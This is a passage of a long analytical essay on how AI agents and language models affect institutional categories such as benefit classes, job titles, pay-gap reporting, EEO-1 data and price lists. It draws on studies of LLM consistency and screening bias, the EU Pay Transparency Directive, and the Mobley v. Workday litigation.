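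It is also uncertain who would gain. Agents that reveal what their owners want make it easier for firms to charge each customer a different price, which may produce better matches or just extract more money. Many economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences by making search easier, but those differences largely persisted. Responsibility for an agent's mistakes is also unsettled. It could rest with the person who delegated the decision or with the firm that built the agent. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive covers software, which moves some way towards holding the firm responsible. Shahidi and colleagues leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), by Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, reaches the compatible conclusion that the outcome depends on how mechanisms and institutions are designed.

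Rothschild warns that researchers often compare AI agents with an ideal, nearly omniscient decision-maker, when they should compare them with the people and systems the agents would replace. This helps Krier's case, because the relevant comparison is with an actual planning committee, with its lobbyists and empty public gallery, and even a clumsy agent might do better. Rothschild also distinguishes agents that help somebody choose from agents that commit that person's money, where mistakes do much more harm. The truck scheme needs agents that commit money thousands of times a day.

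Most experiments on cooperation between agents have taken place in synthetic environments. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* announced one with real people, partly inspired by Krier's essay, for June 2026 at a pop-up village in Healdsburg, California. The organisers hoped to attract more than 500 people over four weeks, and planned to give everyone who stayed more than a day an agent that could propose dinners, make introductions and negotiate community decisions. This is a sensible place to start, but the guests have chosen to be together and have little to lose. A harder trial would have a real haulage company bargain with the households on a real street, then ask an auditor a month later to work out why one household got 5 pence and its neighbour £3.

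## Does AI abolish categories or only hide them?

Krier's agents and Plurality's adaptive offices are attractive because they seem to let institutions stop simplifying people. Farrell and Shalizi think institutions would still be simplifying them, because a model is itself a simplification. If they are right, an agency that replaced its benefit classes with a language model would still group people, but nobody would have written the groups down.

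### What a model leaves out

*AI as Social Technology* starts from the work of Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist who studied how people with limited attention cope with a world too complex for them. They rely on simplified representations, or coarse-grainings. Even macaques do this when they exchange signals of submission. The troop arrives at a rough consensus about who would beat whom, so no animal has to remember every past fight. A price is a coarse-graining of everything that went into making a product, and a census class is a coarse-graining of somebody's life. A language model is a coarse-graining of its training text.

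Every simplified description loses information. Developers train a statistical model to do well on average, so it gains accuracy in common situations and loses it in rare ones. That is bad for small groups, people who seldom appear in the training text, and anyone whose situation is new. The model may also give no sign that a case is unusual. Farrell and Shalizi cite the observation that an official who meets an odd case may rethink the policy because of it, whereas software applies its existing boundary, possibly with great confidence.

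The loss also favours some people over others, as grain grades favoured Chicago's elevator operators. If a model gives too little weight to illnesses that come and go, it favours people with steady ones.

A farmer could at least name the grade, but Farrell and Shalizi argue that some of the groupings inside a language model may match no human concept, and that researchers can identify others only roughly. People can't correct for an omission, or easily complain about it, if they can't tell which parts of a file the model ignored. They expect this to lead to more, and stranger, political conflict over AI in government.

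It is hard to dispute that models lose information and that the losses favour somebody. The claim that these losses are nameless is more speculative, and Farrell and Shalizi word it cautiously. A research field is devoted to identifying the models' internal groupings, and it may succeed well enough for an auditor's purposes.

### How a model groups cases

Conventional software follows rules of the form "if this, then that". A neural network, the kind of program behind language models, has no such rules. *Artificial intelligence and the state* (Törnberg, Söderström and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference with photographs of cats. Many of them show fur, paws or pointed teeth, but no single feature appears in every one. During training, the network compares its answer for each picture with the correct one and adjusts millions of internal weights to reduce the error. After training, a large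 number of features jointly determine its answer. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein used the term "family resemblance" for this kind of likeness, in which the members of a group have overlapping traits but no single trait is common to all.

The same thing happens with people. Suppose the disability agency uses a form to grant support to anyone who can't walk more than 50 metres, and three people apply. Ana can walk 60 metres but then has to lie down for the rest of the day. Ben can walk 40 metres and Carl 45. The agency would reject Ana and accept Ben and Carl.

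A model turns each file into a long list of numbers. Suppose there are only two, and that Ana's file becomes (0.8, 0.3), Ben's (0.7, 0.4) and Carl's (0.1, 0.9). The last step weighs the numbers, say 60 times the first plus 20 times the second:

Ana: 60 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.3 = 54

Ben: 60 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.4 = 50

Carl: 60 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.9 = 24

If support starts at 45 points, Ana and Ben get it and Carl doesn't. The model groups them differently from the form, which separated Ana and Ben and treated Carl the same as one of them.

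Ana's result looks like an improvement. Carl's is harder to judge. The first number may reflect how badly a condition disrupts daily life, in which case Carl may manage well. Or it may reflect how closely a file resembles those that officials approved in the past, in which case Carl's result may be due to his doctor's short letters. The number has no label, so Carl can't tell which it reflects, and the agency may not be able to either.

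Groups of some kind are unavoidable when an organisation scores many people. An agency that gives 100,000 applicants whole-number scores from 0 to 100 has 101 possible scores, so at least 991 people must share one. The agency treats those people alike, and in that sense they are a class. But they are not a standard category, because nobody fixed the terms of membership in advance. AI therefore doesn't end classification, though standard categories may not survive.

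Törnberg and colleagues draw the much starker conclusion that a cluster of learned features can't become a subject of politics at all, because it matches no existing identity. When officials record race as a variable, however crudely, critics have something to dispute.

One of their own examples suggests that this goes too far. Amazon trained a hiring system on past applications and withheld the applicants' gender, but the system picked up gender from other cues and rejected women. Törnberg and colleagues report that the fault went unnoticed for years. Once people noticed, they could easily say what was wrong, because the hidden grouping matched a category everybody already used. If the system had marked down people whose previous employers used a particular style of reference letter, it would probably have run for longer.

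### Classes that nobody announces

Farrell had already written about hidden classification with the sociologist Marion Fourcade in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023). They compare algorithms with what Scott called high modernism, the state's confident remaking of society to fit its own plans. They accept that machine learning discards far less information than a bureaucracy does, but they question whether people know how an institution has classified them.

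People who know how they have been classified may accept the label, dispute where its boundary lies or deny that they belong, and officials may then change the category. Netflix sorts its viewers into more than two thousand "microcommunities", which respond only to what people watch. A viewer's choices change which one they belong to and might in principle create a new one, but viewers cannot object to being in a microcommunity if they don't know it exists.

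Until the 1970s, American lenders routinely judged applicants by gender, marital status or neighbourhood. Redlining, the refusal of loans in poor and mostly Black districts, was visible to anyone who looked at a map. After the law forbade such categories, lenders turned to individual risk scores. Later systems could draw on signals as weak as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. Farrell and Fourcade argue that the scores avoided blatant discrimination but made it harder to see the remaining disparities and harder for people to recognise that others were in the same position.

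People campaigning against redlining could point to a line on a map, while people campaigning against the use of battery levels in credit scores would first have to find out that lenders used them. That doesn't make redlining preferable. The visible category itself did the harm, and a Black applicant with a good repayment record had every reason to want a personal score.

Farrell and Fourcade describe classes that keep adjusting to new data. Their description fits advertising and social media better than it fits language models. Advertising models are cheap to re-estimate, as Farrell and Shalizi point out, but the largest language models are so expensive to train that developers rarely update them. An agency could in principle keep an old version and run a disputed case through it again. It would also have to keep the hidden instructions it gave the model, since an operator can change those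 overnight.

The planners in Scott's *Seeing Like a State* chose their categories first and then made society fit them. *Learning Like a State* (Fourcade and Gordon, 2020) describes a "dataist" state that collects whatever data it can and lets categories emerge from the patterns. In one pilot programme, city health inspectors worked with Google to choose which restaurants to inspect, based on residents' searches about symptoms of food poisoning. The more usual approach is to require safe procedures in every kitchen. Cooks can read those procedures beforehand, but they have no way to prepare for an inspection prompted by a pattern of searches.

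A state that relies on databases notices only the parts of life they record. Italian officials experimented with an "income meter", which compared people's recorded spending with the income they declared. Fourcade and Gordon think it might catch a small business that takes undeclared cash. It would be useless against a billionaire who hides money in offshore trusts, because that person's spending is unlikely ever to exceed their declared income.

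Algorithms can also make an old category more rigid. Peru uses a household targeting system, SISFOH, to decide who is poor enough for social support. Cordella and Gualdi (2026), in *AI public value creation*, argue that its standardised classifications narrowed policy aims to what officials could quantify, and that rigid execution replaced officials' discretion. They call the danger lock-in, where a definition of public value that was once open to argument becomes part of the technical infrastructure and is hard to change democratically. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees*, a summary of the study, concludes that governments should keep such systems open to challenge, not that they should avoid AI.

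IJNet's *Uncovering algorithmic harm in Peru's pension program* describes older adults whom SISFOH missed and who were excluded from a state pension, Pension 65. Reporters gathered their testimony and argued that the algorithm measures urban poverty badly. They also set out to write guides on how to appeal, which was possible because the excluded people knew exactly which benefit they had lost.

Decisions can be opaque even when the software is simple. Fourcade and Gordon recount how a new budget tool in Idaho cut disabled people's benefits under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. It took four years and a class action with four thousand plaintiffs to establish that gross mistakes in a spreadsheet had caused the cuts.

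### What a model can use that a form cannot

Models lose information, but not necessarily as much as forms do. Farrell and Shalizi themselves describe how a language model could combine paperwork from a field office in Nebraska with statistics from Florida and national data from Washington, which no filing system could do.

Hiring experiments give a rough idea of the advantage. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested screening methods on 102 invented candidates for 17 occupations, with known differences in skill and experience. Simple keyword matching, which like a form registers only whether the expected terms appear, scored the stronger candidate higher in just under half of the pairs. The best language model did so in 78 percent, although it was a small model from 2024.

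Larger models do much better. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote résumés to match 186 real job descriptions, then added or removed relevant qualifications. Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model of 2025, chose the better-qualified candidate 96 percent of the time.

A model can also reconsider. The form has no box in which Ana can explain that a short walk costs her the rest of the day, but she could tell a model and have a new decision in seconds. This is a real gain for Ana. An overseer, however, has to know whether the answer changed because of the new fact or would have changed anyway. Suppose that a repeated request reverses a refusal one time in twenty for no reason at all, and that each attempt is independent. Somebody who asks ten times then has a 40 percent chance of at least one approval:

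1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

In that case the agency would be rewarding persistence, and so it matters a great deal how consistent the models are.

### Do models treat like cases alike?

The simplest test is to submit the same text more than once. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) put each of 500 hard questions to leading models twenty times, with randomness set to zero where the model allowed it. The questions came from court cases in which the judges had disagreed. On the same question, the models sometimes decided for one party and sometimes for the other.

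Newer models are more consistent, at least on easier material. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) had six models apply a written rule to Korean support conversations, three times each. The models' agreement with themselves ranged from 0.74 for GPT-5.4 nano to 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Running a model repeatedly on identical text provides a baseline for tests of rewording, because a model whose answers vary anyway will also appear to react when the wording changes. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for models that act as judges, accounts for this. An apparent effect may be no larger than the baseline variation. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a test of contract reading, Gemini 3.5 Flash changed 7 and 5 of 90 labels when the experimenters altered the workload or the order of the requested answers, and 6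 and 9 of 90 when they altered nothing.

The largest of these experiments used 2,939 real dilemmas from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) made small changes to the stories and collected about 129,000 judgements on the altered versions from four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Trivial edits, such as a different time of day, changed 7.5 percent of verdicts. That is hardly more than noise, since the same model gave different verdicts on the same story in 4 to 13 percent of cases. Retelling the events from a different point of view changed 24.3 percent of verdicts.

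An office that used such a model might therefore decide differently depending on whether an applicant wrote "I" or a social worker wrote "she". The way the office asked the model for a decision would matter even more. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed only how they asked, for instance by requesting the explanation before the verdict, the verdicts matched 67.6 percent of the time.

Chen and Xiao found worse results for résumés. They rewrote each one without changing the qualifications, by adding padding, turning bullet points into paragraphs, polishing the prose or imitating file-conversion errors. This changed the result of between 28.5 and 45.6 percent of the models' comparisons, against 4 to 5 percent for keyword matching. The figures overstate the problem for current systems, because all the models were small and old and the rewriting preserved many of the keywords. Some pairs of candidates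 were also equally qualified, so a tiny shift in score could count as a reversal. Still, the experiment illustrates the trade-off between forms and models. The best model was good at finding the better candidate, which keyword matching could hardly do, but it was much less consistent.

Rewording seems to affect recent models less. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) paraphrased 262 questions about choices such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first, and detected no reliable shift in the choices of four models. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each gave the same verdict on both wordings in at least nine of ten pairs. Ten pairs is a very small sample, but the result agrees with that of the first study.

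The order in which résumés are presented can still affect which one a model chooses. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four open-weight models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. All four chose the stronger of two résumés much more often when it came second. When it came first, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nemotron 3 Ultra chose it less than half the time. An employer can avoid this by scoring every résumé separately, or by running each comparison in both orders and rejecting any result that changes.

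No such remedy exists for disagreement between models. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* reports that agreement between models from different companies was only 0.71 when the rule was in English and 0.55 when it was in Korean. Asking the models to write a rationale before giving a verdict raised these figures to 0.78 and 0.64. In 36 cases, the client mentioned an exception only indirectly, so the literal and intended readings of the rule differed. Models followed the literal reading in 43 to 92 percent of these verdicts, depending on the model. Two offices that publish the same rule but buy different models could therefore, in effect, enforce different rules.

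### Categories that people can cite

Roy and colleagues also looked for discrimination by caste. They made 80 versions of each résumé, some with surnames from groups that the Indian constitution protects and some with other surnames. On average the surname made no significant difference, so an auditor who compared the two groups would have found nothing wrong.

Individual scores could still differ widely. For one IT job, GPT-OSS-120B gave 85 points to both "Pooja Nadar", who had a protected surname, and "Pooja Duraisamy", who did not. After the experimenters removed the same two qualifications from both résumés, Nadar scored 55 and Duraisamy 78. In another case, a different model favoured the protected surname by 23 points. Roy and colleagues picked out these pairs afterwards, so the pairs don't show how often such gaps occur. But because the gaps run in both directions, caste can't generally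 explain them, and Nadar would have no other group membership to cite.

The experimenters could recognise unequal treatment only because they had fixed the relevant qualifications themselves. Castleman and colleagues define two candidates as equal for a job if they have the same relevant attributes, which requires a list of those attributes. Overseers need such a list too, even though a model can work without one.

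A named category has a membership test that people can state and apply without the organisation's help. An unnamed grouping is a set of cases that a system treats alike although nobody can state such a test. Under the 50-metre rule, Carl can point out that he can walk only 45 metres, and the agency must either accept him or explain why not. If he is given a score of 24 instead, he can only insist that he deserves more.

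An organisation can also announce one category but sort people by another that it never names. The backend engineering job in Roy and colleagues' experiment required experience with databases, automated testing and a common type of web interface. When the researchers deleted all three from the résumé, MiniMax-M3's average score for the candidate fell from 72 to 59.5, but it still shortlisted the candidate every time. An employer using it would have published requirements that had no effect on the shortlist, and a rejected applicant who relied on them could not have known this.

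## How can unequal pay or hiring be detected without job titles?

An applicant who can't tell which requirements counted has little chance of showing that an employer was unfair. Courts have long got round this difficulty by looking for a comparator, and they seldom try to work out what a particular worker deserved. If a woman shows that a man doing the same job earns more, the employer has to explain why.

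Job titles make comparators easy to find. *Positions, Not People* (2026), an essay about personnel software, describes how these systems record positions, each with a job code and a grade, rather than the people who fill them. A firm can count positions, compare them with industry figures and cut some from a spreadsheet without meeting the people affected. The essay objects that two people with the same code may matter to the firm in very different ways. One of them, for example, may be the analyst who handles the hardest questions from three other teams. An employer could reasonably want to pay that analyst more, but colleagues can notice the extra pay and ask about it because they share the same code.

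### What European employers must report

The Pay Transparency Directive (European Parliament and Council, 2023) requires larger employers to report regularly on the gap between men's and women's average pay, as a percentage of the men's average. They must do this even if nobody has sued, both for the whole firm and for each "category of workers". Employers define these categories by grouping people who do the same work or work of equal value.

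In the European Commission's draft, which EU Monitor reproduces, employers grouped workers by the directive's criteria but specified those criteria themselves. Legislators evidently saw the danger in that, and the final text is stricter. The grouping must not be arbitrary and must rest on objective, gender-neutral criteria, and workers' representatives take part where national law or practice gives them a role.

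A pay gap of 5 percent or more in any category can lead to a joint pay assessment, a detailed audit by the employer and the workers' representatives. According to National Law Review, this happens only if the employer cannot objectively justify the gap and does not fix it within six months of reporting it. Employers with at least 150 workers report first, starting in June 2027. Workers can also ask in writing for the average pay of men and women in their category, and the employer has two months to answer.

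Most member states missed the 7 June 2026 deadline for writing the directive into national law. Only Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia met it, according to National Law Review's *EU Pay Transparency* (2026). By September Greece had joined them, and Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale* counted 22 states that had not finished. Belgium, Estonia and Poland had enacted parts of it, and 13 more were working on drafts. In Austria, according to Deloitte's *EU Pay Transparency Directive Legal Tracker*, five of the federal states applied pay transparency to their own public services as of 20 November, but no private employer was covered. Many firms therefore have time to reorganise their jobs before they file a first report.

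### Eighty analysts with eighty roles

Take an invented firm with 200 employees, of whom 80 have the title "analyst". The 40 men among them earn 50,000 euros on average and the 40 women 46,000:

(50,000 − 46,000) / 50,000 = 8%

The gap doesn't prove discrimination, because the men may have been there longer or may work nights more often. But it is above 5 percent, so the firm has to give a reason for it that other people can check, close it, or go through the joint assessment.

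Now the firm uses a language model to write each analyst an individual role, based on past projects and what the manager thinks that person does best. Nobody's pay changes. If every role counts as a category, the firm has 80 categories with one person in each, so no category can have a pay gap between men and women.

The firm must still report a gap for the whole workforce, but that figure may not reveal unequal pay among the analysts. Suppose the other 120 employees, 80 men and 40 women, work in the warehouse and all earn 30,000 euros. Across the firm, men then average about 36,700 euros and women 38,000. The firm would report that women earn 3.6 percent more than men, even though warehouse pay is equal and women analysts earn 8 percent less than the men who are analysts.

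Putting 80 similar jobs into 80 separate categories would be unlawful, because the categories are arbitrary and the directive also requires employers to keep pay structures that let people compare the value of jobs. But someone has to suspect a breach first, and the report meant to raise suspicion shows nothing wrong. A firm might also lose the comparison unintentionally, by writing individual roles because staff like them.

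### Rebuilding the group from the work itself

Without job titles, overseers can still compare the pay of people whose work has equal value. The directive's four main criteria for value are skills, effort, responsibility and working conditions, and none of them depends on a title. An evaluator can give each role points for each criterion. Suppose an analyst who forecasts prices scores 30 for skills, 20 for effort, 25 for responsibility and 5 for working conditions. Another analyst, who looks for fraud in insurance claims, scores 35, 20, 20 and 5. Both total 80, so their work has equal value even if they share no task. The method can also find comparators whom a search by title would miss, such as a personnel officer who scores 80.

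The result depends on where the evaluator draws the lines. Suppose the firm sorts its 80 analyst roles into an upper band that pays 52,000 euros and a lower band that pays 44,000, and that 30 men and 10 women are in the upper band. The averages are exactly what they were before:

Men: (30 × 52,000 + 10 × 44,000) / 40 = 50,000

Women: (10 × 52,000 + 30 × 44,000) / 40 = 46,000

Everybody within a band earns the same, so the pay gap the firm must report has fallen from 8 percent to zero. That is right if the upper roles really demand more, but not if managers described the men's work more grandly and the model turned those descriptions into roles. Scoring the roles with points can't settle this when the evaluator takes the points from the same descriptions. An overseer would need evidence of the work itself, such as who signed off which forecasts. When the employees shared a title, the firm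 had to explain why the men earned more, but now the overseer has to explain why the roles are less different than they look, which is much harder.

Very small groups also make chance pay gaps more likely. Suppose pay for work of equal value varies around 50,000 euros with a standard deviation of 5,000, for reasons unrelated to sex. In groups of two men and two women, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 5 percent in either direction about 62 percent of the time. In groups of forty men and forty women, it would do so about 2.5 percent of the time. A firm that divides its staff finely could produce so many false alarms that nobody takes a genuine warning seriously.

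European judges dealt with individually adjusted pay long before AI. The Danish company Danfoss paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage but added personal supplements for qualities such as flexibility and training, and employees couldn't see how the company calculated them. Men's average pay was 6.85 percent higher than women's. In 1989 the European Court of Justice held that an employer with a totally opaque pay system must prove that it doesn't discriminate if a female employee shows that, across a relatively large number of employees, women earn less on average than men.

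The directive goes further. An employer that fails in its transparency duties may have to prove that it did not discriminate, and a worker with no real comparator may use statistics or argue about how the employer would have treated a man in the same position. This seems to be the best protection available, because a firm that makes its pay hard to examine then has more to prove. But the protection is incomplete, because a worker at the firm with eighty roles would first have to persuade a court that those roles should be treated as one group. The union in Danfoss could compare men and women within grades, which the company still had.

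### Ten American categories, and the vote to drop them

Many employers in the United States have to report their workforce in job categories set by the government. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees, and federal contractors with at least 50, have filed an annual form called the EEO-1 with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against discrimination at work. The form gives the number of men and women, and of workers of each race and ethnicity, in ten broad job categories, according to *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026). The firm would have to put our eighty analysts into one of the ten, whatever it called their roles. As with the railway accounts of 1907, the categories belong to the regulator, so a firm can't abolish them by reorganising.

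They are very coarse, and the form counts people without recording their pay, so it would not have revealed the 8 percent gap. It can show that a company has hardly any women managers. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that the EEOC has used the reports to find disparities within particular companies and to guide investigations. The agency receives more than 88,000 complaints a year (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*), and it has used the data to decide where to focus.

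On 21 July 2026 the commissioners voted 2–1 to approve a proposal to end the requirement. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate to make their numbers look balanced. The majority also considered the reports unnecessary, burdensome and "potentially unconstitutional" (quoted in Bricker's *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements*). Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat, voted against. Proskauer, another law firm, advised employers that their duty to file had not yet changed.

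Power's work on auditing supports Lucas's worry, since it gives good reason to expect that organisations will manage whatever number an overseer collects. But ending the count would also stop the EEOC from finding disparities that nobody has complained about, just as employers gain the means to do without categories of their own.

American workers have weaker legal grounds for comparison than Europeans. The Equal Pay Act of 1963 uses almost the same four criteria, but it covers jobs that are substantially equal in content, not different jobs of equal value. The analyst who forecasts prices might therefore not count as a comparator for the one who looks for fraud. In other discrimination cases, claimants often rely on a colleague who was "similarly situated". A federal appeals court held in *Lewis v. City of Union City* (2019) that such a colleague must be like the claimant in all material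 respects. If roles were written individually, every employer could argue that no colleague meets this test.

Under the legal theory of disparate impact, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. Suppose a screening tool recommends 30 percent of applicants under 40 and 20 percent of older ones. The older applicants can rely on that difference without each finding a matching younger applicant, but they must also identify the practice that caused it, and the employer may still be able to defend the practice.

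The federal government has largely withdrawn from this kind of enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact. The EEOC's guidance on assessing hiring software was also deleted. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still bring these claims themselves. The most important current claim is about hiring software.

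### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used recruitment software from Workday, and got none of them. Some rejections allegedly came within hours. In February 2023, Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers.

A hundred rejections are weak evidence of discrimination by themselves. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) cites the plaintiffs' figures of more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance independently, roughly one in 2,700 people who applied a hundred times would be rejected every time. With so many people applying, chance alone would produce many such cases. Finding out whether the software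 played a part requires comparing how it treated older and younger applicants as groups.

In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley, who is suing Workday, to notify other applicants and invite them to join the case. Workday's recommendation system was allegedly a single policy that made everyone over 40 compete on unequal terms. Judge Rita Lin found that whether it had that effect was a question with the same answer for all the applicants, even though they had different qualifications and wanted different jobs at different companies.

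Without job titles, overseers could still treat everyone whom the same system has judged as one group and compare them. This works only if there is a single system, which Workday disputes. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes filings of 10 November 2026 in which the company asked Judge Lin to break up the group. Workday argues that the case concerns three features, built by two companies and trained on different data, which each customer switches on and configures for itself. More than 11,500 organisations use its software. If each of them instructed a language model in its own words, the argument for treating them separately would be stronger.

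One of the disputed Workday features still sorts people into standard categories. It compares a résumé with a job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Judge Lin suggested that Workday could count as having denied a recommendation to an applicant labelled "low". If the software had instead written a paragraph about each applicant, the court would first have needed a way to sort the paragraphs.

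More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of them. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages. In 2025, Lin had expected that graduation years and work histories could often be used instead. Overseers in general can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them, and a company can truthfully say that it never collected that information.

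Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. We would expect this if the features did nothing, but people who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly report rejections, whoever rejected them. A proper test would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants at the same employers before and after those employers switched the feature on.

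The plaintiffs have won several procedural rulings. In March 2026, Lin held that job applicants as well as employees can bring disparate-impact claims about age (HR Dive, 2026). In July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). The plaintiffs now also want to represent applicants on grounds of race, sex and disability, and the hearing is on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

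### Testing the software with made-up applicants

An overseer who can run a screening system can easily create a comparator instead of having to find one. They submit a résumé twice, changing only the name, and see whether the score changes. Researchers have long tested employers for discrimination by sending them pairs of invented applications. Software makes this method much stronger because it can score both versions in thousands of comparisons without wasting managers' time.

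*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models scored women somewhat higher than men with similar qualifications, and scored Black men lower. At a typical cut-off, this could change the chance of being hired by around one to three percentage points. No single applicant could detect a difference that small, but it adds up over millions of applications.

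Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that whether models show bias depends on how the employer sets up the screening. In simple tests, telling the models not to discriminate seemed to remove the bias. With realistic details added, such as a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page and an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent, all the models tested favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, with differences in interview rates of up to 12 percent. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They could also react to a college that hinted at race, and their written reasoning gave no sign of it. Mobley's lawyers make a similar point about Morehouse College, a historically Black college listed on his résumé.

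All these models are now old, so the numbers matter less than the disagreement about who is disadvantaged. A model that passed its developer's tests might still discriminate in either direction once an employer has added its own instructions, so overseers need to test the system as the employer runs it. Such a test doesn't require job titles, but it does require permission, which an applicant can't demand.

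Tests of this kind, like equal-treatment law, work best for average differences between groups. They are far less useful to someone like Pooja Nadar, whose low score in Roy and colleagues' experiment had no visible connection to caste.

### Groups that no law protects

*The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), by the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, examines algorithms that sort people by traits such as owning a dog, scrolling quickly or using a particular web browser, and by combinations of signals that have no name. Discrimination law mostly covers a fixed list of traits, such as sex, race and religion. Lawyers usually defend that list on the grounds that people can't change these traits, or shouldn't have to, and that societies have long mistreated people for them. People who scroll quickly have no such history of mistreatment, so they don't qualify for protection.

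Wachter argues that groups created by software deserve protection. If you don't know that an employer's software marks you down for how you scroll, or if its criteria change every month, you can no more control the result than change your birthplace. Wachter calls this artificial immutability. The remedy would be to examine the criteria as well as the groups, and to require that the criteria be stable, open, supported by evidence and ethically acceptable.

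Existing law may reach more of these cases than it seems to, because many unusual criteria are proxies for protected characteristics. Lin dismissed a cancer survivor's disability claim in March 2026 because the complaint did not explain how the software disadvantaged disabled people. The amended complaint alleges that the software used gaps in employment and patterns of medical leave, which often go with illness. If that is true, disability law can indirectly protect people with gaps in their CVs. Wachter accepts that such proxies exist, but is concerned with groups that don't overlap with any protected group.

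A deeper objection is that arbitrary treatment may not be wrong in itself. Employers have always turned people down for silly reasons, and the law mostly lets them. Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that one arbitrary rejection is usually not a moral wrong, but that it becomes one when many employers use the same system, or systems trained on the same data, and the same person is rejected everywhere. On this view, an applicant rejected for scrolling fast has a serious complaint if thousands of employers use the tool, but hardly any if only one firm does. Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness so that nobody is rejected every time for the same bad reason. This would spread the harm more fairly, but it would also make auditing harder, because auditors could no longer assume that different results for similar applicants point to a fault.

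Legislators could leave the list of protected traits open, as the European Convention on Human Rights does when it forbids discrimination on any "other status". Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022) examine that option in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*. An open list could cover traits such as scrolling speed. But every selection disadvantages somebody, so employers would have to be ready to justify even a preference for candidates who can spell to a judge.

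*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models favour résumés they generated. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who had used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. People who write their own résumés are not a protected group and probably never will be, so a longer list of protected traits would not help them. A duty to justify hiring criteria would, because an employer would find it hard to argue that this preference is relevant to the job.

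## What replaces price lists, insurance classes and credit rules as a check on markets?

A job applicant who suspects unfair treatment has to find another applicant to compare with. Shoppers rarely need to do this, because the price tag shows what the next customer will pay. Insurance and loans have no price tag, but under American law, insurers file their rating classes with state regulators, and lenders must tell applicants why they were refused. These checks become harder to use when software treats every customer separately.

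### The price on the shelf

Haggling was common in shops until the nineteenth century. Department stores such as John Wanamaker's in Philadelphia switched to fixed, marked prices, partly because an owner with hundreds of clerks couldn't rely on each of them to bargain well. Shops adopted price tags for their own convenience, much as firms adopted job titles, but outsiders now use the marked prices too. Rivals undercut them, journalists compare them between shops, and statisticians use them to calculate inflation.

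Some laws also depend on standard prices. In a declared emergency, California generally forbids sellers from raising the price of essentials by more than 10 percent. An inspector can easily enforce this if a case of water cost everybody $5 before the flood. If the shop used to charge between $4 and $7 depending on the customer, a price of $7 afterwards could be a 75 percent increase for one customer and no increase for another.

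In July 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, ordered eight suppliers of pricing software and advice to describe their products. Six months later, FTC staff (2025) published early findings based on documents from six of them, including Mastercard and McKinsey. Together the suppliers had at least 250 clients, among them grocers, clothes shops and online casinos. Their tools could record how far somebody scrolled down a page, or that they left an item in the basket, and use this to choose a discount or reorder the search results. Several suppliers said their tools increased clients' revenue by 2 to 5 percent.

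These findings are better evidence of what the software can do than of what shops do with it. Many of the examples are hypothetical. In one, a shopper picks fast delivery for infant formula, and the software classifies them as a rushed parent who won't look hard at prices. Some tools set only one price for a whole group of stores, and some suppliers denied that their tools set individual prices. Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, complained that the outgoing Democratic majority had rushed out summaries of a couple of months' documents.

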